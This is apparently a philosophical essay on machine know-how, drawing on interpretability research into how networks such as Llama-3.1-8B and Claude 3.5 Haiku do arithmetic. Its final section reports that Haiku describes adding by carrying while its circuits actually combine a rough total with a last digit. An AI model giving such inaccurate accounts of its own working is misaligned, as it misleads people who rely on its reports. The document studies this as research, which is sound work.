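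Bäckström and Gustafsson think Ryle would reject the question of what one would have to add to a calculator to make it intelligent. On their reading, he denied that intelligent action is unintelligent behaviour plus an extra ingredient, whether an inner thought or a more complicated set of reflexes. That fits his view that a clown who trips on purpose is doing one thing and not two. But it doesn't tell us which performances are intelligent, so for machines we are left with his practical tests.

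### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, discuss a definition very like theirs. A person *x* knows how to do something if and only if, for some way *w* of doing it:

1. *x* knows *w*, and
2. *x* knows that *w* is a way of doing it.

Suppose *x* is a girl who rides a bicycle. The first clause requires her to be familiar with an actual way of riding, such as leaning and steering as she does. The second requires her to know that it is a way to ride a bicycle. Neither requires her to describe it, and while riding she can think of it as "this".

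But the definition seems to count some people as knowing how to do something when they don't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim too. The beginner believes it, and it is true. He now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he still doesn't know how to swim. Intellectualists often reply that knowing how requires knowing this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching someone else doesn't provide. Critics find the phrase obscure and suspect that it brings in know-how under another name.

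Carlotta Pavese, the same article reports, clarified the idea by comparing it with a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations a given system can execute and specifies how to combine them. Similarly, someone who thinks of swimming in a practical way has broken it down into movements she can make. But the comparison also suggests that a calculator already has the practical half of what know-how requires. It lacks the factual half, because nothing in it seems to amount to knowing that its procedure is a way of adding.

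### The skater who gets it right by mistake

Bengson and Moffett argue that a champion figure skater may know how to do a quintuple salchow, a jump with five turns in the air, even though she can't do one. But it sounds contradictory to say that she knows how to add and can't. They attribute the difference to the concepts involved. Knowing how to add requires a reasonable grasp of addition, which nobody has without being able to do simple sums. Someone who is asked repeatedly for 1 + 1 and writes 1, then 0, then 11 doesn't have it. Neither does a child who has merely memorised that one and one make two. The skater, however, can grasp what a salchow is without being able to jump one.

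Bengson and Moffett then argue that ability isn't enough for knowing how either. Suppose Irina wrongly believes that a salchow starts from the front outside edge of the skate, when it starts from the back inside edge. A neurological condition makes her body do the jump correctly whenever she tries to do it as she imagines it, and she never notices the difference. She can do a salchow reliably, but they deny that she knows how to.

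In a second version, her coach has told her the correct sequence, so she knows that it is a way of doing a salchow. But she mistakes the back inside edge for the front outside one. Her condition again makes the jump come out right. She now satisfies both clauses of the definition, yet she would consistently mislead anyone she tried to teach. Bengson and Moffett therefore add a third clause, that *x* minimally understands *w*. This means that *x* has a correct and complete conception of *w* and a reasonable grasp of the concepts in that conception.

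Irina's jump succeeds in spite of what she is trying to do, so it is natural to deny her credit for it. But her case may show only that a false idea of the method prevents know-how, not that know-how always requires a true one. Bengson and Moffett call this reply ad hoc because it doesn't explain why misunderstanding should matter if understanding doesn't. A fairly simple explanation is that Irina is acting on her false idea, whereas someone with no idea of the method isn't acting on a mistake.

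A five-year-old who can ride a bicycle is the obvious test case. Bengson and Moffett answer that her riding is good evidence that she knows how, but is not the knowledge itself. They also say the understanding they require can be very slight. A neuroanatomist and a child may both know how to wiggle their ears, though the neuroanatomist can think of this as contracting the auricular muscles and the child only as doing *this* to *these*. This lets them keep the third clause, but having a conception as slight as the child's is hard to distinguish from simply being able to do the thing.

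### Calculators, networks and cyclists

People disagree about such cases more than the arguments suggest. *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality* (Farkas, 2018) cites a survey about a ski instructor who successfully teaches stunts he has never been able to do. In the survey, 81 percent of people said he knows how to do them, while some philosophers find it obvious that such a coach does not. Hungarian, Farkas's native language, has two ways to translate "knows how to", and the claim that the instructor knows how to do the stunts seems true in one translation and false in the other.

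Farkas therefore sets ordinary usage aside and proposes defining practical knowledge more narrowly, as a reliable ability that someone has developed or refined by reflecting on how to succeed. People usually learn to swim this way, by paying attention to their movements. Turtles can swim too, but they lack practical knowledge in this sense because they didn't develop or refine the ability through reflection.

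The four views have these consequences for know-how or, in Farkas's case, practical knowledge:

| View | Pocket calculator | Trained network that adds | Cyclist who can't explain riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | No, it meets a standard without applying it | Only if it can notice and correct its mistakes | Yes |
| Stanley and Williamson | No, it knows no facts | Only if it knows that its procedure is a way of adding | Yes, if she knows that "this" is a way to ride |
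| Bengson and Moffett | No, it does nothing intentionally | Only if it also has some grasp of addition | Yes, if she has a slight understanding of what she does |
| Farkas | No, it has never reflected on its adding | No, if its training involved no reflection | Yes, if she paid attention while learning |

All four views can credit the cyclist with know-how, so being unable to state its method isn't what rules out the calculator. The network is harder to classify, partly because it is unclear how to find out whether it grasps anything. Bengson and Moffett credit chimpanzees with knowing how to extract termites from a nest, and would credit other animals with know-how if the best explanation of their behaviour required it. A reliable ability may be enough to explain what caddis fly larvae do. The same test seems reasonable for networks, but applying it means asking what inside them explains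 their answers.

### A language of a hundred sentences

Noam Chomsky explained people's command of grammar by saying they know its rules tacitly, without being able to state them. In 1970 W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules these were, since many sets of rules fit the same behaviour. The philosopher Gareth Evans used a miniature language to show how to answer Quine's question. Budding (2025) takes up the question for machines in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

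Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its hundred sentences combines one name with one predicate, as in "Anna sings" or "Ben runs". One speaker might have a separate disposition for understanding each sentence. Another might have only 21 states, one for each name and predicate and one for combining them. Both speakers understand the same sentences, and perhaps neither can say how.

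The two speakers would learn the language differently. Ten well-chosen sentences are enough to include every word once. Once the second speaker has worked out from these, and perhaps a few more, what each word contributes, she should understand the remaining sentences without further lessons, while the first speaker has to learn each of them separately.

The two speakers would also lose their understanding differently. If an injury destroyed the second speaker's state for "Anna", she would stop understanding all ten sentences about Anna and no others. If it also destroyed her state for "sings", she would lose 19 sentences in total, because "Anna sings" belongs to both groups. The first speaker could lose "Anna sings" and still understand "Anna runs". A single injury might happen to destroy ten of her separate dispositions at once, but it is unlikely that patient after patient would lose exactly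 the sentences that share a word.

The same reasoning applies to sums. Someone who looks up answers in a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 will get one sum wrong if the table has one misprint. Someone who adds column by column and carries, using a small table of single-digit sums with a misprint for 6 + 9, will get 199 wrong, because the error affects every sum with a 6 above a 9 in either column. So we can tell from someone's mistakes which method she uses, without asking her to describe it.

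### Davies's conditions

Martin Davies made this kind of test more general in 1990. According to Budding, he set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: if several steps from input to output share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: inputs that are alike in meaning share a physical property, and this property determines which mechanism handles them.

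Evans's second speaker satisfies these conditions if, for example, a single state is at work whenever she understands a sentence about Anna. An ordinary calculator probably satisfies them too. Its numerals stand for numbers, at least to its users. It represents a given digit by the same voltages in every sum, and the same circuit adds that digit each time. So tacit knowledge in this sense is close to having internal steps that correspond to those of a method, which is much less than the views in the table require.

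Davies denied that neural networks of the kind he considered could have tacit knowledge. Such a network represents a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If inputs about coffee have no property in common, different mechanisms may handle them. The network then lacks syntactic structure, and so lacks the causal systematicity that Davies required for tacit knowledge.

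### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding argues that language models can meet a weaker version of the condition on inputs. A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding thinks it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have similar embeddings, as long as the model processes them by a shared mechanism.

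The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from 2022 experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted its internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence correctly, then restored the activity bit by bit to see what brought back the right answer. This led them to certain parts of the network's middle layers. They then altered one of those parts to insert a new claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

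The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only the targeted sentence. Budding also describes an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, after which the model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate. Editing a model in this way resembles Evans's test, but with a deliberate alteration instead of an injury.

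Closeness of embeddings gives this argument little support. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and so tend to have similar embeddings, but a model needs to treat them differently. The argument depends on whether inputs that are alike in the relevant way go through the same mechanism, which is already the condition of causal systematicity. Budding may also concede too much to Davies. In most language models, a given word starts with the same embedding in every sentence, and context changes it only in later layers, so something like Davies's original condition holds for single words where they enter the network. It fails for two descriptions of the same thing that have no words in common.

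The editing experiments are better evidence, but they don't settle how the model worked before the edit. Budding acknowledges that Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be. An edit might also give the model's answers a common cause they didn't have before. If a pupil had memorised a hundred separate sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and a teacher told her to answer "Rome" whenever anyone mentioned it, all her answers would change together. Removing something from the network and seeing which answers disappeared together would be closer to Evans's test.

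Still, the results make it plausible that GPT-J had tacit knowledge of some facts in roughly Davies's sense. They don't show that it had tacit knowledge of a method, since the location of the Eiffel Tower isn't a way of doing anything. Researchers can look for tacit knowledge of a method for addition by tracing a network's circuits to see whether the same mechanism handles a 6 and a 9 in every sum that contains them.

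### Reciting the rules of chess

Even if a model has tacit knowledge, it may be able to use that knowledge for very few purposes. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or feed it to an enemy. By contrast, Evans's speaker uses her state for "Anna" only to understand sentences. *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (Broersen, 2025) argues that even the facts a chatbot can state have no influence on how it behaves in conversation.

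Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot asked for the rules states them perfectly, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know. It also plays fairly well, until it suddenly makes an illegal move. It may recommend an opening against a certain famous player, but if you say you are that player and start a game, it may not use that opening. According to Broersen, this happens because the chatbot learned to talk about chess from texts about chess and to play from records of games, and nothing connects the two.

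To show that more training wouldn't help, Broersen imagines a chatbot trained on texts in which the stated rules of chess are wrong but the games follow the correct ones. It would recite the wrong rules but play by the correct ones, without detecting any conflict. On this view, ordinary chatbots are more consistent only because the people who wrote their training texts were more consistent.

Even if the thought experiment is right about the imagined chatbot, it doesn't show that other models' statements are disconnected from their moves. Training on contradictory texts might keep the two separate, while training on consistent texts might connect them. Similarly, one could build a thermostat whose display and switch used different sensors, but that wouldn't show that ordinary thermostats are built this way. People can also learn a rule and a practice separately. For example, many people condemn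 split infinitives but use them.

There is also some evidence of a connection. When the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, it also changed the landmarks the model mentioned on the way there, so the stored fact affected more than one kind of answer. Broersen could reply that describing a walk is still only stating facts, which the argument exempts because the behaviour and the knowledge are then the same thing. Instructions are harder to explain away, since a written procedure helped Qwen3-32B with 35-digit sums. Broersen concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt can be a basis for behaviour, but whatever a chatbot writes also becomes part of the text from which it continues. If it first writes out how a knight moves, that sentence can affect its next move just as a user's instruction can.

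So the claim that a chatbot's stated knowledge is never the basis of its behaviour is too strong, though Qwen3-32B's faulty records of its own working show that the connection can be poor. Broersen is more convincing about what happens after a mistake. A person who notices that she has broken her own rule gives a reason or an excuse, then changes the rule or her behaviour. A chatbot often apologises and makes the same mistake again, because it was trained to apologise when users complain.

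Ryle would have objected to Broersen's expectation that a competent player's moves rest on rules the player can state. Ryle's chess player may have forgotten how to state the rules and still know how to play. An illegal move counts against a chatbot's know-how whether or not the chatbot can recite the rule it broke.

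## What methods do trained networks turn out to use?

Researchers have worked out how a few trained networks do arithmetic, and most of the methods they found are not ones that children learn at school. These methods are hard to find because no one drew a diagram of the network, like the circuit diagram that shows an engineer how a pocket calculator adds. Anyone who has a copy of a network can read its settings, but there may be billions of them, and no one chose them to do a particular job.

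### Testing for a method

A researcher who suspects that a network adds by carrying might first look for an internal state that corresponds to the carried 1. She could, for example, fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts from the network's activity whether the last digits add up to more than nine. If the probe works, the network contains that information but may not use it, as the failures of Llama-3.2-1B on long sums suggested.

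She can also switch the state off and see whether the network answers 85 for 36 + 59. The answer has to be 85 specifically, because damaging almost any active part of a network will produce some wrong answer.

The most convincing test copies a state from one question to another. The sum 31 + 52 is 83, with nothing to carry. The researcher runs the network on 36 + 59 and records the state that seems to hold the carry. Then she runs it on 31 + 52 and replaces the corresponding state with the recorded one. If she is right about the state, the network should now answer 93. Random damage would be unlikely to produce 93, and far less likely to produce the predicted wrong answer for hundreds of different pairs of sums.

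Such tests apply Chalmers's what-if conditions to a real machine. They also face the problem Sutter and colleagues found with complicated translations between a method's steps and a network's states. Researchers therefore tend to allow only simple translations and to check each one on questions they didn't use to find it. This helps, but researchers still have to think of a method before they can test for it.

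### A clock with 113 hours

The clearest example comes from a very small network, a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to do addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. Modulo 113, 60 + 70 is 17. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

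The network turns out to treat numbers as angles. An ordinary clock is enough to show how this works. Each hour is 30° of the circle, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles by the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*

sin(*u* + *v*) = sin *u* cos *v* + cos *u* sin *v*

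For 8 and 6 this gives:

cos(240° + 180°) = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sin(240° + 180°) = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

The network then has to pick an answer. It gives every candidate *c* a score, the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible, but on a 12-hour clock its neighbours score 0.87, and on a 113-hour clock they score 0.998. To separate them, the network does the same calculation on several dials that turn at different speeds. On a dial of frequency 5, each hour moves the hand five-twelfths of the way round, so neighbouring hours are nearly opposite each other. These are the scores on a 12-hour clock with dials of frequency 1, 4 and 5:

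| Hours from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Every dial gives some wrong answer a high score, but they disagree about which one, and only the right answer does well on all of them. The actual network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Apart from the weight that each frequency gets, its score for a candidate is roughly:

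score(*c*) = sum over the five values of *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Frequency 14 alone can barely tell the right answer from a number eight away, which scores 0.998. Frequency 35 gives that same number −0.99.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network uses trigonometry. Its middle stage has 512 neurons, each of which outputs a single number. For 433 of them, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency nearly matched the output, and the network stayed as accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons' outputs with the formula's values. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error. Removing everything except those frequencies cut its measured error by 70%, which would be very odd if trigonometry were only a loose description of what the network does.

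For about the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorised the sums it had seen. From then until about round 9,400, the trigonometric method developed inside it, but its results on new sums stayed poor. It began to get nearly all the new sums right only after further training had removed the memorised answers, a late jump known as grokking. So for thousands of rounds it contained parts of both methods, and someone who saw only its answers to familiar sums wouldn't have noticed.

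Researchers later found the same trigonometry in a network that generates images, as described in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026). But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same task. Its title suggests that these mechanisms have something in common at a more abstract level, so whether two networks use the same method may depend on how much detail the description of the method includes.

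Multiplication modulo a prime looked messier for a while, because the network's activity seemed spread over all the frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from how researchers had analysed it. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, just as 12 does. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the network's activity involved only a few frequencies. A network can appear to lack a tidy method simply because nobody has described it in the right terms.

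### Rules of thumb and a spiral staircase

That network only did addition, whereas a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. The model passes its input through a series of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then produces one piece of text. The Llama 3 models treat each whole number from 0 to 999 as a single piece, so they can answer 36 + 59 after one pass, without writing out any intermediate steps.

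Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) describe the kinds of heuristic in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* Some neurons respond when a number falls within a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder when divided or has a certain digit pattern, and others when the two numbers are equal. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour results between 80 and 100 and another might favour results ending in 5. No single neuron works out the sum, and the model answers 95 because the neurons' combined support for it is greatest.

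The rules can be rough. The researchers classified one neuron as favouring results from 4 to 6. It promotes 5, 005 and 05 most strongly, but the ten numbers it promotes most also include 948 and 891.

Naganna and colleagues looked for these neurons in three Llama 3 models and found that the models used many of the same ones whether a problem was written in symbols, as a story or as Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer may already be present, so copying their activity may simply copy the correct answer. The experiment still suggests that the late stages of the calculation work in much the same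 way in all three formats.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that language models use trigonometry to add. According to the summary in *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), the models place numbers on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. If ten steps make a full turn, then 36, 46 and 56 are directly above one another, so the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size. This shape would be useful for adding, but finding it doesn't show which parts of the model do the adding or how.

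### 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often has many unrelated roles, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret, and followed which features influenced which others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the technique in *Circuit Tracing*.

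The model splits the sum in two. On one path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a total near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for a total ending in 5. Together these pick out 95. (When asked, the model said that it had carried the 1.)

This is close to combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, which gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

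The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that people memorize. It is also active in text that doesn't explicitly ask for a sum. In a table of astronomical observations where previous periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, the feature is active as the model predicts that a period starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In a list of references, it is active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

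The swap succeeded, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The result is better evidence of tacit knowledge of a method, in Davies's sense, than moving the Eiffel Tower was, because the same feature handles a 6 and a 9 in plain sums, observation times and citations.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their technique gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. The replacement model also reproduces the original imperfectly, although they made the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They don't explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

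### Six months after August

A language model could use a 12-hour clock like the one above to work out which month comes six months after August. Earlier researchers had found that language models do arrange the months in a circle. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, instead of moving round that circle.

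The model answered 82% of questions correctly when they asked about a month up to a year ahead, 92% for weekdays up to a week ahead, and 97% for hours up to a day ahead. When the researchers doubled those ranges, it got every month question right if the answer fell before the end of the year, but only 55% if the count ran past December. This suggests that the model doesn't simply move around a circle, since on a circle going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May.

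The main evidence comes from swapping parts of the model's internal states between questions. The researchers first searched for a few directions in those states (8 of 4,096 for months) that carried the starting month, the number of months to add or the answer. If they take the starting month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", the model should answer December. On new pairs of questions, swaps made just before the neurons of layer 18 produced the predicted answer 93% of the time for the starting month and 98% of the time for the number of months. Just after those neurons, the inputs were no longer cleanly separable and the answer had appeared. The same happened at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

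They then swapped states between different tasks. When they put the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February, and such swaps worked about as often as the model gets month questions right on its own. They also put the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. In more than 60% of these swaps, the model gave the expected total, here 14, or that total plus 100. They suspect the extra 100 appears because month questions never need a hundreds digit. The model never answered with a month. When the state came from a question whose answer was September, the model gave 9 or 21, depending on whether the count had passed December, so it hadn't yet subtracted 12 at this stage.

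The swaps also helped locate the model's errors. For example, the model gets the month wrong for "twenty months after October", which requires adding 20 to 10 to get 30. In 63% of swaps from month questions it had answered wrongly, the total inside the model was still correct, so it had added properly but failed to turn the total into a month.

Within layer 18, 28 neurons do most of this work. They make up about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. The researchers measured accuracy with those neurons switched off, and again with every other neuron in the layer switched off:

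| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | Only those 28 on | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

(The normal scores in this test differ slightly from those above.)

The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, whatever the task. They work like the dials in Nanda and colleagues' network, but their speeds suit decimal numbers rather than a year of twelve months. For 14, the group with period 2 indicates an even number, the group with period 10 indicates a number ending in 4, and the groups with longer periods distinguish 14 from 34 or 84. The group with period 2 has two neurons, one for even totals and one for odd. When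 the researchers switched off only these two, the model moved some probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

Oddly, Llama-3.1-8B is bad at the same problem in mathematical notation. It did worse on (*a* + *b*) mod 12 than on months, even over the same range of totals, and the same was true of mod 7 and mod 24. It can evidently add 6 and 8 and turn 14 into February, but "mod 12" doesn't lead it to do the equivalent with numbers.

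Some of Feucht and colleagues' results are untidy. When they moved the model's totals for weekdays into ordinary sums, the totals came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5, and they don't know why. When they tried to change the model's answers by turning its dials directly, they had to exaggerate the change tenfold, and the answers to some questions, such as which month is three months after January, hardly changed. They also didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

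Not every model adds this way. Juan and colleagues tested Gemma4-12B-it, which can read sums from text or pictures. The directions that best match regular waves accounted for 84% of the effect of swapping answers in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma. Gemma also stores a total differently depending on whether the sum came as text or as a picture. Directions found for one format recovered about 53% of the effect when reused for the other, and rotating and rescaling them raised this to 91%. So the numbers were arranged in nearly the same way for both formats, but the arrangement pointed in a different direction.

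### Two circuits for one task

Researchers often describe what they find as a circuit, a group of parts and connections that together carry out a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether each task has only one circuit in GPT-2, mostly using language tasks rather than arithmetic. One task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The model passes if it gives Mary a higher probability than John, so guessing would be right half the time.

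Researchers searched a trained network for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do a task with all the others switched off. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but each got every example right. After 20 such searches, the circuits had used 7,382 connections between them, and only 11 were common to all of them. The pattern was similar for eight other tasks, one of which involved computer code.

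Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal use. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because when they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though almost all of the second circuit remained. Perhaps the 96 connections the two circuits share are very important, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Either way, showing that a circuit can do a task alone doesn't establish that it does the task when the whole network is running.

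There are also about 32,500 connections to choose from. This allows so many possible subsets that a determined search may well find many that work, and the researchers explain their result in a similar way. Finding these circuits is harder than finding a computation in Putnam's rock, because each circuit has to give the right answer for many sentences. But the result could be better evidence of what can be cut out of a network than of how many methods the network uses.

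A researcher who doesn't know that a dataset mixes two tasks might also mistake two mechanisms for one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition was useless for the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions recovered little of the model's performance on addition. Yet a search on the mixture returned a single circuit that did well on both tasks, and nearly all of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits.

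Different tasks may also give nearly the same circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition. With one technique for finding circuits, any two tasks' circuits in the Gemma-2 models shared most of their components, and the circuits for a logic task and the task about names were identical. The model presumably does not use the same method for both of those tasks.

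### One method, several or none?

A circuit is a set of parts and a method is a series of steps, so a network's circuits needn't match its methods one to one. Two circuits in one network could run the same algorithm, just as a child and a cash register may in Marr's example. So the results for GPT-2 don't prove that it has several methods.

Asking what each part contributes is a more useful way to tell whether a network has several methods or one. Some networks contain more than one method for the same question. The clock network had both memorised answers and trigonometry for much of its training. Lindsey and colleagues also found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Either path could produce the answer without the other. The neuron for even totals, however,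 could never produce 14 by itself. It determines one part of the answer and other neurons determine the rest, so they are parts of a single method.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each day's jurors read earlier jurors' notes and add their own, some careful and some careless. If one group had stayed at home, others would have covered for it. Queloz and Beckmann use the comparison to argue for a new account of understanding, but it also describes how models work in some cases. It fits the two routes to Austin well. It fits addition in Llama-3.1-8B less well, because switching off 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. Still, 24% is far above guessing, so something else in the model must contribute to the sums.

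Whether a collection of heuristics counts as a method depends on what one expects of a method. The model adds up the support that its heuristics give each number. Every step of this process is fully specified, but that is true of everything a network does.

A stricter test is whether something about addition itself explains why the combination should give the right sum. For the clock network, the explanation is that only the true total gets the top score at every frequency. Llama-3.1-8B's method has nearly as good an explanation, because a number's position on dials of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 identifies it within a hundred. A miscellaneous set of rules that happened to overlap in the right places would have no such explanation. It would work wherever training had supplied enough rules, so one would have to check each region of numbers separately.

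Real models are probably somewhere in between. The two descriptions also overlap more than the title *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* suggests. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 4 is a rule of thumb by one classification and a wave with period 10 by the other. It seems fair to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B have a method for small sums, with several parts that work side by side. Rai and colleagues found a little more support for this when they compared circuits for five pairs of variants of addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In three pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In the remaining two, only one variant's circuit worked for the other.

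VanLehn warned that a method attributed to a pupil may exist only in the marker's mind. The warning has much less force for a network when swapping part of its internal activity has changed its answer from 1995 to 1998, because nobody can do an equivalent test on a pupil.

### One pass, written steps and code

In all the arithmetic described so far, the model writes down no intermediate steps. This limits its methods, because it has a fixed number of layers, and carrying digits through a long sum requires many steps in sequence. Parallel paths suit the model better, but they work only for the range of numbers that training has prepared them for. This is consistent with the collapse in accuracy on longer numbers, though it may not be the whole explanation.

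A model that writes its answer one digit at a time still seems to work out later digits in advance. Juan and colleagues found directions in Gemma's internal states that hold the total but barely affect the digit the model is about to write. When they replaced the total with another that has the same first digit, such as 52 with 57, the model still wrote the 5, but in 78% of cases its next digit matched the new total. Someone adding on paper works from right to left so that each carry is ready when she needs it, but Gemma has to write the left-hand digit first, even though it may depend on a carry from the right.

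A model can use other methods if it is allowed to write out its working. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to multiply in writing. For 5,847 × 2, the model writes 7 × 2 = 14, records the 4, carries the 1, then writes 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and continues this way until it reaches 11,694. The text serves the same purpose as the note that Turing's clerk leaves for himself between sittings. The model's own circuits still have to produce each small step, such as 4 × 2, in a pass or two. So the model may use the school method for the whole problem and a different method for the steps, much as a child who has learned to carry still knows 6 + 9 by heart.

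The choice of models also limits how far the findings apply. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the Llama models and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. Gemma 4 is newer, but the researchers switched off its ability to reason before answering. A model that reasons at length may use circuits like these for single steps and use its written reasoning to organise the rest of the work.

Ben Slama and Armetta also tried letting a model pass its multiplications to an outside program. This often gave perfect accuracy on simple tasks, but they point out that the model itself doesn't learn to multiply, because an ordinary program does the multiplying. The model has to recognise that a problem calls for multiplication, pass on the right numbers and put the result in its answer.

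## Can a trained model say what method it uses?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again within that conversation and found the same features at work as before, so the model hadn't switched to carrying. Its reply describes a correct way to add, but not the one the model used.

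The researchers think that Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contained many explanations of sums, written by people who carry digits, and it learned to produce similar ones. Those explanations didn't describe how to add in a single pass, so it developed its own method as training adjusted its settings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for general readers, gives the same explanation, but only as a possibility. The explanation is plausible because ordinary training scores a model's text without comparing it with the circuits that produced it, so nothing would have corrected Haiku's false account of how it adds.

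A child usually learns the method and the explanation in the same lesson. Her teacher tells her to carry the 1, she does it, and later she can repeat the words. That is a good reason to believe her when she says she carried the 1, but it doesn't apply to Haiku.

### When a report counts as knowledge

If another model did carry and said so when asked, its report would be accurate. But Haiku says the same thing without carrying, so the other model might be right only by luck. To know its own method, a model must give a report that depends on that method, so that it would have given a different report if it had added another way.

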